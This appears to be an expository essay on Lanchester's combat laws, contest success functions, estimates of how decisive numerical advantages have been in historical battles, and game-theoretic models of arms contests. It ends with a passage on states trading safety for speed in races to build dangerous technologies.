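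Slavík and Švígler study a commander who must divide an army among several simultaneous battles and can't move anyone later. Suppose an army of 1,000 faces 1,000 equally effective enemies on each of two fronts. Under the square law, it destroys 1,000 of them if everyone goes to one front, but only 268 if half go to each. Under the linear law, it destroys 1,000 either way. To inflict the most losses under the square law, the commander should send each front either nobody or exactly enough soldiers to destroy the enemy there, with at most one exception. A commander who has enough soldiers to win everywhere and wants to save as many of them as possible should instead divide them in proportion to the number needed to win each battle.

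### Quality against quantity

Under the square law, numbers matter more than quality. Doubling a side's numbers quadruples its fighting strength, while doubling the effectiveness of each fighter only doubles it. The table shows how much more effective each fighter must be to make up for being outnumbered.

| Outnumbered by | Effectiveness needed, square law | Effectiveness needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
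| 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 5 to 1 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 10 to 1 | 100 times | 10 times |

At 3 to 1, each fighter on the smaller side has three enemies shooting at it, so it lasts a third as long as it would in an even fight. The smaller side also has only a third as many fighters. To make up for both disadvantages, each of them must be nine times (3 × 3) as effective as an enemy fighter.

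A side with a few excellent fighters should therefore look for one-to-one fights, and a side with many ordinary fighters should look for open ground, where they can attack together. Some biologists see both strategies in ants. Army ants attack a nest in a mass. Many slave-making ants raid nests where the defenders outnumber them, and they release chemicals that break up the defence into one-to-one fights.

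### The Me 262 and cheap robotic aircraft

The RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies the square law to aircraft. According to ScienceBlog's news account of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that advantage. The RAND team thinks 9 to 1 is probably about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

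The report's example of 950 cheap drones defeating 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, uses the same arithmetic. Under the square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. Under the linear law, the jets' strength would be 2,700 and the drones' 950, so the jets would win with about 194 left.

Which aircraft is the better purchase also depends on which law applies. According to an estimate in ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. To be worth its price, the jet would have to be 22 times as effective as the drone under the square law (4.7 squared), but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. A jet nine times as effective would therefore be worth buying only under the linear law.

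MacKay gives a reason to doubt that the square law applies to such lopsided battles. A small, technologically superior force easily finds targets among a huge number of enemies, but those enemies can't all attack it at once. The early stages then follow something closer to the linear law, even though everyone is aiming. Whether 950 drones could all attack 300 jets at once therefore matters more than the exact value of the 9.

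The 9 also needs a clear definition. ScienceBlog describes the jets as able to kill nine enemies for every one they lose, but under the square law, that ratio equals the ratio of effectiveness only when the two sides have equal numbers. If the jets achieved it while outnumbered 3 to 1, each would be 27 times as effective as an enemy aircraft, and the enemy would need about 5.2 times as many aircraft to match them.

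On 10 April 1945, American bombers and their P-51 escorts shot down 30 of 50 Me 262s and lost 10 bombers to the jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *April 10 1945*. This fits the idea that better aircraft can lose to more numerous ones, but it doesn't test the square law, because the jets were trying to reach the bombers and the bombers were trying to reach their targets, not simply fighting each other to the last aircraft.

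### When capability can be copied

Every human pilot needs separate training, but software that can fly one aircraft can be copied to a thousand others. ScienceBlog lists further savings, such as doing without ejection seats and life support, and storing the aircraft for years like missiles. If copying makes each unit cheaper, the square law magnifies the benefit. Making every unit 10% more effective adds 10% to fighting strength, while cutting the cost of each unit by 10% lets the same budget buy 11% more of them, which adds 23%. Doubling the price of each unit is worthwhile only if it makes the unit more than four times as effective.

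MacKay shows that a force can't become stronger just by dividing itself into smaller units, although the square law seems to imply that it can. Suppose we count each pair of soldiers as two units instead of one. The side now has twice as many units, each half as effective, which appears to double its strength. But the enemy also disables these smaller units twice as fast, so its strength doubles too, and the result of the battle is the same. Splitting capability into more units helps only when a smaller unit is harder to destroy than its size would suggest. This may be true of drones, if the enemy needs one missile to bring down an aircraft whether it is cheap or expensive.

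Copies can also share a weakness. If one jamming signal disables all 950 drones, they are no harder to defeat than a single aircraft. Copying the software doesn't produce more airframes, fuel or ammunition, so the number of units that can fight depends on whichever of these is scarcest.

### Luck and the limit of the ratio form

In Lanchester's equations, the side with slightly more fighting strength always wins. They are what the ratio form becomes when decisiveness, m, grows without limit. If we use fighting strength as the measure of capability, the odds on the first side are

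(a·x² / (b·y²))^m

When 1,100 fighters face 1,000 equally effective ones, the ratio of strengths is 1.21. The larger side's chance of winning is 55% when m is 1, 87% when m is 10 and 99.99% when m is 50. The linear law is the same limit, but with strengths a·x and b·y.

The 2 in the square law does not correspond to m = 2 in the ratio form. If we measure capability in soldiers, the ratio form with m = 2 gives the side with 1,100 a 55% chance of winning, while under Lanchester's equations it is certain to win.

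One way to add luck back to the model is to let each fighter score hits at random, with Lanchester's rates as averages. If the fighters are equally good, a side with 10% more of them wins about 65% of the time at 11 against 10, 88% at 110 against 100, and 99.99% at 1,100 against 1,000. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds that the weaker side can win only if the battle passes through a point where the two sides are about equal. From there, each side has about an even chance of winning, so the chance that a battle ever becomes even is about twice the chance of an upset, or roughly 23% at 110 against 100.

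Lucky shots matter less in a large battle because they tend to cancel out. But bad weather or a foolish order can affect a whole army at once, so adding more soldiers doesn't remove that kind of luck. The near-certainty that 1,100 soldiers will beat 1,000 is therefore probably too high for a real battle.

### Missile salvos

Lanchester's equations describe gradual losses. Warships that exchange missiles suffer theirs in bursts, and they can shoot down some of what the enemy fires. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, published a model of this in 1995. If x ships fire at y ships, then in one salvo

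ships lost by the second side = (s·x − d·y) / h

where s is the number of accurate missiles each attacker fires, d is the number each defender can shoot down, and h is the number of hits that put a ship out of action. The loss can't be less than zero or more than the whole fleet.

Suppose s is 4, d is 3 and h is 2, and 12 ships meet 10. The larger fleet fires 48 missiles, of which 18 get through and disable nine ships. The smaller fleet fires 40, of which four get through and disable two. In the next salvo the larger fleet disables the last enemy ship without further loss. It loses two ships in all, compared with more than five under the square law. With 14 ships it would lose none, because it could shoot down all 40 missiles.

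If each ship instead fires eight accurate missiles, a fleet of 12 and a fleet of 10 destroy each other completely in the first salvo. The larger fleet gains nothing from its extra ships unless it fires first. Under the square law, the larger side always has survivors.

### Misuses of the square law

The most basic misuse of the square law is to apply it to units that can't all engage. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* includes a formula in which a force's total rate of killing grows with its numbers at first and then levels off. Under this formula, small forces follow the square law and large ones follow the linear law. Doubling an army whose killing rate has already levelled off therefore doubles its strength instead of quadrupling it.

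Terrain can have a similar effect. If 2,000 soldiers have to come through a mountain pass 200 at a time, and 1,000 defenders can all fire at the exit, the attackers are in the same position as the ten separate groups. Comparing the total numbers would wrongly predict that the attackers win.

Another misuse is to weight the numbers before squaring them. MacKay describes a practice of counting 1,000 troops and 20 tanks as 1,600 units, with each tank worth 30 soldiers. Squaring that gives a strength of 2,560,000. The correct method is to multiply the average effectiveness by the square of the actual number of units, 1,020, which gives 1,632,000. Even this method assumes that the enemy's fire falls on tanks and soldiers alike and disables them equally easily, which is rarely true.

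The equations also leave out retreat, since the fighting continues until one side has nobody left. In practice, 1,000 soldiers who meet 2,000 may withdraw after losing 100. By then the enemy has lost only 48 soldiers, compared with the 268 it would have lost in a fight to the end.

The model also leaves out reinforcements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes it as two isolated forces that receive none. Adding later arrivals to the starting total doesn't fix this, because their timing matters. If 2,000 reinforcements reach the battlefield 200 at a time, an enemy with 1,000 soldiers may be able to defeat each group before the next one arrives.

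## Estimating how much a small edge matters

How often 1,100 soldiers beat 1,000 depends on decisiveness, which we have to estimate from records of past contests because neither Lanchester's equations nor the contest success functions determine it. The usual method is to collect contests whose inputs and winners we know, fit the competing functions to them, and see which fits better.

### How the fitting works

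Suppose the larger side outnumbered the smaller two to one in each of 100 battles and won 75 of them. Its odds of winning were 3 to 1, so in the ratio form 2^m = 3, and m is about 1.58.

Real battles occur at many different ratios, so researchers estimate m by maximum likelihood. For each value of m they try, they calculate the chance of winning that the formula assigns to the actual winner of each battle, then multiply these chances together. The value with the largest product fits best. They estimate k in the difference form the same way. If both forms have the same number of adjustable parameters, the one with the larger product fits the records better.

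The sample must include some upsets, because if the stronger side won every time, a larger m would always fit better and there would be no best estimate. Jia and colleagues describe a similar condition for rating contestants from their results. For every way of splitting the contestants into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other.

Lopsided contests are much more informative about the exponent m than close ones. Distinguishing an m of 0.7 from an m of 3.4 takes about 240 battles when the sides are matched 110 to 100, but only about 11 when they are matched two to one. Most of what we know about small edges is therefore extrapolated from large ones using the contest function.

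### Estimates from two sets of battles

Hwang fitted both forms to 315 battles in European wars of the seventeenth century, though about a third are from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The records give the winner, the loser and the number of soldiers on each side, and the estimates control for the armies and the war. For the Second World War, Hwang used 188 observations from battle data collected by Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel. The table shows the ratio-form estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from Hwang's standard errors, and what they imply for two otherwise equal sides.

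| Battles | Unit of capability | m | Chance with a 10% edge | Chance with a 100% edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth century | Soldiers | 0.70 (0.47 to 0.94) | 52% | 62% |
| Second World War | Combat power | 3.42 (2.1 to 4.7) | 58% | 91% |

A 10% edge does not come close to deciding a battle in either case. A 100% edge nearly decides it in the second case but not in the first.

The results of the 315 older battles are about 300,000 times as likely under the best-fitting ratio form as under the best-fitting difference form. But the ratio form predicted the right winner in only slightly more battles, 213 compared with 206.

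The two forms' predictions differ most for very large and very small armies. With Hwang's estimate of k, about 0.00002 per soldier, the difference form gives 200,000 soldiers an 88% chance of beating 100,000, but gives 2,000 only a 50.5% chance of beating 1,000. The ratio form gives 62% in both cases. Hwang also fitted the family of functions that contains both forms, in which ρ is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with the ratio form but not the difference form.

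Other researchers have found it much harder to tell such functions apart. Jia and colleagues describe two studies from the 1960s that compared the difference form with the probit and reached opposite conclusions. They also describe a later survey, which concluded that a convincing test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Hwang's data made the comparison easier because the armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers.

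The Second World War estimate needs more caution. Hwang could fit only the ratio form, because Dupuy's data give only the ratio of the two sides' strengths. The 188 observations also look like 94 engagements entered twice, once from each side, since the smallest ratio is exactly the inverse of the largest. If so, the true interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the one in the table.

The estimates also don't show that a small edge in numbers mattered five times as much in 1944 as in 1644. Combat power is Dupuy's measure of a force's total strength, which adjusts troops and weapons for the circumstances of the battle. A measure that captures more of what decides a battle should give a higher m, even if warfare hasn't changed. Hwang's own comparison exaggerates the contrast further. It gives the rate at which 10,000 extra soldiers raise the chance of winning as 8 percentage points in the older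 battles and 245 in the later ones, but the second figure leaves out a division by four and should be 61.

Decisiveness may well have changed over time for other reasons. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain the growth of powerful European states after 1500 by the increasing importance of money for military success. If they are right, an m estimated from spending in one century can't safely be used for another.

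### Where the curve is centred and where it flattens

According to Hwang, Dupuy studied 81 engagements from 1943 and 1944, found that the Germans consistently fought better than the Allies, and used this to explain the slightly off-centre curves that Hirshleifer mentioned.

A difference in quality moves the whole curve sideways. If each German soldier were worth 1.2 Allied soldiers, the two sides would have equal chances when the Allies had 120 soldiers for every 100 Germans. An analyst who assumed a 50% chance at equal numbers would misread the results on both sides of that point. Hwang avoided this error by adding a constant for each army.

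According to the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017), Dupuy also found that an advantage in combat power of three or four to one rarely brought better results than two to one, whether in casualties, ground gained or missions accomplished. His data came from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Attackers sometimes gained a little from the extra strength, and defenders gained nothing. Dupuy thought this was because larger forces suffer more confusion, and because units usually retreat or change their plans long before they are destroyed.

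Hwang's estimate fits this pattern reasonably well. With an m of 3.42, moving from equality to a 2:1 advantage raises the chance of winning from 50% to 91%, while moving from 2:1 to 4:1 adds only another 8 points.

### Tests of Lanchester's laws

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing each army's daily losses with the losses that Lanchester's laws predict. The linear law is the only one in which an army's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's.

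Hwang cites two studies, by Engel in 1954 and Samz in 1972, as verifying Lanchester's law with data from the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. But Engel had daily figures only for the Americans, so the number of Japanese still fighting each day came from the model. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted the laws to daily records from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, or consistently better than the others.

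The laws may be so hard to tell apart because their predictions differ too little. Suppose each army loses a tenth of its strength over two weeks. By the end, daily losses should have fallen by 10% under the square law and by 19% under the linear law. Losses in a real battle can easily double or halve from one day to the next as attacks begin and end, which hides a difference of nine percentage points.

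The ratio of starting forces alone has also been a poor guide to success. An analysis published by the Dupuy Institute found this in 60 engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, as did the earlier study of older battles that it repeated. Battle records therefore don't yet justify choosing an exponent of 2 over an exponent of 1, and it is better to choose based on the conditions of the fight, such as whether everyone can aim at the same targets.

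### How armies use what they have

Political scientist Stephen Biddle goes further, arguing in *Military Power* (2004) that numbers and technology can matter less than how an army fights. In Hwang's summary, superior numbers can be almost irrelevant, depending on the two sides' doctrine and tactics, which Biddle calls "force employment". Since 1918, the most effective force employment has combined cover, dispersal, suppressing fire and small units that can act independently, with reserves held in depth behind the front. An army that masters these methods exposes few targets even to very accurate weapons.

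The usual measures of national strength predict the winners of wars about as well as a coin toss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American experts carefully counted Iraq's troops and weapons, yet even the closest forecast of American losses was more than twice the actual number, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high. Iraq used its modern equipment badly, whereas North Vietnam had made good use of worse equipment between 1965 and 1972.

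*On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout. Leadership, morale and surprise still mattered, so the results contradict only the strongest version of Biddle's claim that numbers are unimportant. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) found that in conventional wars between 1932 and 2003, control of the air made a country significantly more likely to win the decisive battle, and predicted who would win the war better than other well-known factors did. This seems to favour technology, although air superiority is won partly through better pilots and tactics.

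The two positions can be reconciled. Biddle accepts that numbers can be decisive when both armies know how to fight. In the ratio form, skill multiplies an army's capability, and it varies by much more than 10% between armies. With an m of 3.42, an army that is 10% larger than an equally skilled enemy wins 58% of the time. If each enemy soldier is 50% more effective, the larger army's chance falls to 26%. A sample that mixes skilled and unskilled armies will therefore make numbers look unimportant, even if they matter a great deal between armies of equal skill.

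### Weak sides avoid fights they would lose

Battle records include only the battles that were fought. An outnumbered commander who expects to lose will usually retreat or negotiate, and one who stays to fight often has some advantage that doesn't show up in a count of soldiers. This selection makes the estimate of m too low.

For example, suppose the true m is 3, so that an army twice the size of an equally good enemy should win 89% of the time. If the smaller army fights only when its soldiers are 1.5 times as effective, the larger army wins just 70% of the battles that take place. Someone who compared only the numbers of soldiers would estimate an m of about 1.2.

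The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) shows how flat the pattern can be. The table combines the original categories into three.

| Attacker's numbers | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the defender's | 94 | 54% |
| Equal to or less than twice the defender's | 109 | 59% |
| At least twice the defender's | 40 | 60% |

If 0.75 and 2.7 are typical ratios for the first and last rows, m is only about 0.2. It is hard to believe that more than tripling an army's relative size would have so little effect. The Dupuy Institute attributes this partly to the choice of battles and partly to attackers choosing to attack because they had better training, morale or position. In its set of 30 later engagements, mostly from the First World War, slightly outnumbered attackers won only two out of seven, though seven cases are too few to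 settle much.

### Effort responds to the expected result

How much a side puts into a contest depends partly on whether it expects to win, which can bias estimates of m in either direction. If a government spends more on a war because it has better generals, some of the generals' effect is attributed to the spending, and the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if the favourite relaxes while the underdog works harder, because winners then seem to have put in less than they could have.

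Jia and colleagues describe a study of American professional basketball in which Hao Jia faced the second problem. Teams far ahead rest their best players, and teams sure of their final position may stop trying. Jia therefore removed every game in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, and every regular-season game after 31 March.

A better solution is to find changes in capability that are unrelated to the expected result. *Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) uses changes in world commodity prices. When oil prices rise, an oil exporter has more money for its army, whatever its prospects in a current dispute. Libya, for instance, won a war against Chad while oil prices were surging and lost a later one after they had collapsed.

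Across 742 disputes between 1977 and 2013, a windfall worth 10% of a country's GDP, relative to its opponent's, raised its chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. About a tenth of such windfalls went into military spending. If money helps only through the military budget, 10% of GDP in extra military spending would add about 32 percentage points.

That effect is large, but it comes from a very large increase in spending. Countries in conflict spent about 5% of GDP on their militaries, so an extra 10% of GDP would triple the budget. If the effect scales proportionally, a 10% larger budget would add only about 1.6 points. This is close to the 1.7 points that Hwang's estimate implies for 10% more soldiers in the seventeenth century, although the two studies measure different things.

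### Bad measurements of capability

Chroniclers guess at the size of armies, and no one has a good unit for morale or intelligence. Random errors in these measurements push the estimate of m towards zero, because some battles recorded as two to one were really even, or the reverse. If error accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of the recorded ratios, the estimated m will be about half the true one.

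Systematic errors can make the estimate of m too low or too high. Victors who exaggerate the size of the army they defeated make it too low. If larger armies also tend to have better weapons, an estimate of m based only on the number of soldiers includes the effect of the weapons and is too high. Composite scores such as combat power can also make m too high, because someone who scores an army's readiness after the battle knows who won and may rate the winner more generously.

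### Battles are not wars

A value of m estimated from battles will usually be too low for a whole war, because luck tends to even out over many battles. With Hwang's m of 0.70, an army twice the size of its enemy wins 62% of battles. If the side that wins most of 11 such battles wins the war, and both armies start each battle at full strength, the larger army wins the war 80% of the time, which corresponds to an m of about 2 for the war as a whole.

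The effect is weaker if the same bad general or shortage of supplies affects every battle, and it disappears if one battle decides everything. It can also reverse when a stronger country gives up because victory isn't worth the cost. The choice of battles matters too. Hickman warns in *Engagement-level preponderance and casualties* that concentrating on major battles overlooks the many smaller engagements that also wear armies down.

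Studies of disputes between states have a related problem. Only 1.4% of the disputes that Federle and colleagues examined were full wars, while more than a third went no further than a display of force. So their estimate mostly describes confrontations in which one side could back down without losing much.

### Bracketing when there is little data

Many contests offer far fewer than 315 battles to study. Even if two navies have robotic submarines that have never fought, an analyst can still test whether uncertainty about m matters by trying a range of values.

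1. Turn the question into a verdict with a threshold. Here, the question could be whether the larger fleet has at least a 75% chance of winning.
2. Choose a low and a high value of m, using the most similar contests available. If the known biases mostly make estimates too low, extend the range upwards.
3. Calculate the chance of winning at both ends.
4. Report whether the verdict changes. If it does, also report the value of m at which it changes, which is the logarithm of the required odds divided by the logarithm of the ratio of capabilities.

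The table covers values from 0.7, Hwang's figure for soldiers, to 5, slightly above the interval for combat power. The smaller fleet has 100 submarines, and a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1.

| Larger fleet | Chance at m = 0.7 | Chance at m = 5 | m needed for 75% | At least 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 52% | 62% | 11.5 | No |
| 150 | 57% | 88% | 2.7 | Depends on m |
| 200 | 62% | 97% | 1.6 | Depends on m |
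| 1,000 | 83% | over 99.9% | 0.5 | Yes |

More research on m within this range would not change the conclusion for 110 submarines or for 1,000. For 200, the conclusion depends on whether m is above or below 1.6, so a few dozen realistic exercises at two to one would be well worth running.

The analyst should also make the estimate with both the ratio and difference forms of the function, particularly when the evidence comes from contests of a different size. Suppose 20 submarines beat 10 in three quarters of the exercises. Both forms can match that result exactly. But for a battle of 110 against 100, the difference form still gives the larger fleet a 75% chance, because the gap is again ten submarines, while the ratio form gives it 54%. To find out which form fits better, the navy would need exercises with larger fleets, because more exercises with 20 against 10 would not distinguish them.

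## Working out how the weaker side will respond

A country with 110 divisions may send only 20 to a war, and a rival with 100 may send all of them or none. Capability limits what each side can commit, but each side chooses how much to use. That choice depends on the value of the prize, the resources the effort would use up, and what the other side will probably do. Economists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

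### When one side commits nothing

Hirshleifer worked out an example with the difference form and k = 0.04. The prize is worth 400 to the first side and 100 to the second, and each unit of effort costs 1. In equilibrium the first side commits 65.8 units and the second commits nothing. The first side gets 93.3% of the prize, which leaves it 307 better off after subtracting the cost of its effort. The second side gets the remaining 6.7%, which is worth 6.7 to it.

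The second side stays out because it can never gain more than the effort it puts in. With k = 0.04, an extra unit of effort raises a side's share by at most one percentage point. For the second side, the prize is worth 100, so a point is worth 1, which only equals the unit of effort. For the first side, a point is worth 4, so it keeps adding effort until the next unit would bring only a quarter of a point.

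If the prize is worth 100 to both sides, neither commits anything and each expects to get 50. Hirshleifer calls this two-sided peace, and calls the lopsided outcome one-sided submission.

Under the ratio form, both sides must make some effort in equilibrium. If both commit nothing, either could take the whole prize with the smallest possible effort. If only one side makes an effort, it could cut that effort to almost nothing and still win, but then the other side could compete with very little effort. With m = 1 and prizes worth 400 and 100, the two sides commit 64 and 16, and the first side gets 80%. If the prize is worth 100 to both, each commits 25 and ends up with 25, instead of the 50 it would get if they split the prize without a contest. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* points out that both nations may prefer a negotiated peace to this outcome, but that disarmament won't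 enforce itself, because each would gain by arming slightly while the other had no weapons.

Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw in the ratio form, because peace and surrender do happen. Adding a head start fixes it. If each side begins with a fixed score of 25 and m = 1, a prize worth 100 or less is not worth fighting over, as in Hirshleifer's example.

### Insurgency and war

Hirshleifer's two outcomes leave out contests in which both sides fight. Ewerhart (2021) completed the analysis in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proving that the difference form always has exactly one equilibrium, which falls into one of four types. In the table, the stronger side is the one that values the prize more, after adjusting for differences in costs and fighting ability.

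| Type | Stronger side commits | Weaker side commits |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Nothing | Nothing |
| Submission | A fixed amount | Nothing |
| Insurgency | A fixed amount | Either nothing or more than the stronger side |
| War | Varying amounts | Varying amounts, sometimes nothing |

In an insurgency, the weaker side has to be unpredictable. If the stronger side knew when an attack was coming, it would prepare, and if it knew none was coming, it would save money.

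Suppose k is still 0.04, but the weaker side now values the prize at 200. To make the weaker side submit completely, the stronger side must commit at least 125 units, which is worthwhile only if it values the prize at about 3,800 or more. If the stronger side values the prize at 3,000, it still commits 125 units. The weaker side then attacks with 169 units about 1.5% of the time, winning 85% of those attacks, and otherwise does nothing. If the stronger side values the prize at only 2,000, it can no longer settle on a fixed amount, and the result is war.

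So it is easy to make a side submit when its stake is too small for fighting ever to be worthwhile, but it takes a great deal of effort when its stake is well above that threshold. The threshold is 4/k when a unit of effort costs 1, which is 100 in this example. If better weapons raise k to 0.08, the threshold falls to 50, and two sides that were at peace over a prize worth 100 start to fight, although neither values it more than before. Ewerhart identifies advances in weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its end. The model assumes that negotiation has already failed or was never possible, so it probably exaggerates how often sides fight.

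### Why poorer sides often fight harder

The sides in these examples differ in how much they want the prize. In other contests, they want it equally but one side is richer. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side often narrows the gap in such cases, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

*Contest Models of War* gives a simple version, in which two nations compete for a prize that neither owns. Suppose the prize is worth 400, m is 1, and one nation has 1,000 units of resources while the other has 100. Each commits 100 and wins half the time. The rich nation could commit more, but the extra resources would exceed the expected gain. The rich nation's greater wealth matters only when the poor nation has less than a quarter of the prize's value. If the poor nation has 50, it commits everything, and the rich one commits 91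 and wins 65% of the time. If the poor nation has only 4, the rich one commits 36 and wins 90% of the time.

In Hirshleifer's own model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, which they fight over and divide according to the ratio form. Heley (2022) sets out the equations in a web document also called *The Paradox of Power*. The table shows the equilibrium when the richer side has 200 units, the poorer has 100, and their outputs add up.

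| m | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 111 | 100 | 51 | 37 |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

When one side starts with twice the other's resources and m = 1, the poorer side spends three quarters of its resources on fighting and the richer side three eighths, so they spend the same amount and end up with equal incomes. Once m exceeds 2, the poorer side would like to fight harder but has already committed everything it has. The richer side then ends up with a higher income, but it gets more than twice as much as the poorer side only when m exceeds about 4.3. Below that value, fighting narrows the original gap between them.

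The threshold depends on the size of the gap. It is about 3.4 when the richer side starts with three times as much, and it never falls below 3. For a leader with 110 units against 100, it is about 22, so in this model a 10% lead in resources brings no advantage in income until the contest is extremely decisive.

Hwang's two estimates of m from battle records are both far below 22, though the m for a whole war may be higher.

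Hirshleifer's result also depends on the assumption that everything both sides produce goes into a common pool that they fight over. The richer side has less reason to fight because it has more land and workers to use for production, but in the model its opponent can seize that output. A country that can protect most of its output behind a border or an ocean would lose much less to a poorer rival. The poorer side also doesn't do well in absolute terms. At m = 1, the two sides start with a combined 300 units of resources and spend half of them on fighting, which leaves them with equal incomes.

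Some evidence suggests that people behave as the model predicts. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects, and the results supported the paradox. But the subjects were playing for money in a laboratory, so the experiments are better evidence of how people respond to such incentives than of whether real wars create them.

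### Lower costs

An actor can also be ahead because effort costs it less, for example because it trains soldiers more cheaply. Levine and Mattozzi (2021), in *Success in contests*, measured a contestant's success by what it expects to gain after costs, as a share of the prize. They proved that the contestant with lower costs does better if its costs are lower by the same percentage at every level of effort, or if its cost advantage is large enough. Both results hold whether the contest function takes the ratio form or the difference form.

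A contestant can have lower costs at every level of effort and still lose. Levine and Mattozzi give an example in which the first contestant pays nothing for its first unit of effort and 57% of the prize's value for each further unit. The second contestant pays 43% per unit for the first two units and 57% for each unit after that. Each has a 50% chance of winning if their efforts are equal, and each unit of lead adds 50 percentage points. The first contestant's total cost is lower for any given amount of effort, yet in equilibrium it commits one unit and always loses. The second contestant commits two units, always wins, and keeps 14% of the prize's value after paying for them.

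The first contestant stops because its second unit would cost 57% of the prize and add only 50 percentage points to its chance of winning, while the second contestant's units cost less than they add. An army with a large stock of paid-for weapons may be in the first contestant's position if replacing them is expensive. Its response depends on the cost of the next weapon rather than the average cost of all of them.

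### Why sides that fall behind give up

The paradox of power seems to conflict with another common result, the *discouragement effect*, in which a contestant that falls behind stops trying. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests with many battles, such as long patent disputes and American presidential primaries, where an early loss often has this effect.

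Suppose two equally capable firms fight a best-of-three patent dispute over a prize worth 100, and each round follows the ratio form with m = 1. If each firm wins one of the first two rounds, each spends 25 on the final round and expects a net gain of 25 from it. The leader after the first round therefore has 75 to gain from winning the second, because a win brings it 100 and a loss leaves it with 25. The other firm has only 25 to gain. In equilibrium the leader spends 14 on the second round and the other firm less than 5, so the leader wins that round three times in four.

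One lucky win thus raises a firm's chance of winning the whole dispute from 50% to 87.5%. If both firms kept trying equally hard, its chance would rise only to 75%. So a small early lead can become a large one even though neither firm becomes more capable.

Deng and colleagues show that a longer contest doesn't necessarily give the losing side more hope. In a tug-of-war, where the winner is the first to lead by a set number of battles, the side that is behind gives up almost completely once the gap is large enough, even if the finish is still far away. They attribute this to rules that make early wins count permanently. If the winner needs many battles in a row, or if chance events sometimes return the contest to its starting point, no lead is safe and both sides keep trying.

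Deng and colleagues also cite research in which a severe penalty for losing makes the side that is behind fight much harder than the leader. This matters for balances of power because a state that expects to be conquered has far more reason to keep fighting than a firm that expects to lose a patent.

Both effects can occur because they concern different kinds of weakness. In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side has fewer resources but gains as much from another unit of fighting effort as the richer side does. In the patent dispute, both firms have the same resources, but the next victory is worth less to the one that is behind. To predict how a weaker side will respond, we have to know whether it has fewer resources or less to gain from further effort.

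### When a leader's effort helps the side behind

The leader's effort can also change how much the trailing side's effort achieves. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression when more effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort less effective, and empowerment when it makes it more effective. The ratio form always produces suppression. With m = 1, if the leader's effort is 200 and the trailing side's is 100, one more unit of effort by the trailing side adds 0.22 percentage points to its chance of winning. If the leader raises its effort to 300, that unit adds 0.19 points.

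In research, the effect of a leader's work on its rival depends partly on how well the leader can protect its discoveries. With strong patents and few leaks, more research by the leading firm makes its rival's work less useful. If the rival can copy the results, take products apart or hire the leader's staff, each of its experiments may achieve more. Sorokin and Matros find a similar contrast in politics. News organisations that want favours from the next government may side with the candidate who is ahead, while those that want viewers may give the trailing candidate more attention to keep the race interesting.

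Sorokin and Matros replace the ratio form with a simple formula that allows either effect. A contestant that is behind responds by investing more under empowerment and less under moderate suppression. If suppression is strong enough, both contestants have to vary their effort unpredictably. The discouragement effect therefore results partly from the formula economists usually choose.

The model is static and has two equal contestants, who make the same effort whenever the equilibrium is predictable. It shows how a contestant would respond to being behind, but it doesn't follow a race in which one side leads for years. It also leaves out any direct gain in capability from copying, which would help the trailing side even if it didn't try harder.

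### Races that make disaster more likely

When a technology is dangerous, a side can also respond to a rival by taking more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build something like a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety, so more safety slows it down. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap in performance, as in the difference form.

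The winner then uses the technology. The chance that this goes well equals the winner's level of safety, and otherwise a disaster hits both states equally. If it goes well, the loser still gets some benefit, but less when the enmity between the two is greater. With an enmity of 0.9, losing to a rival that uses the technology safely is worth a tenth as much as winning.

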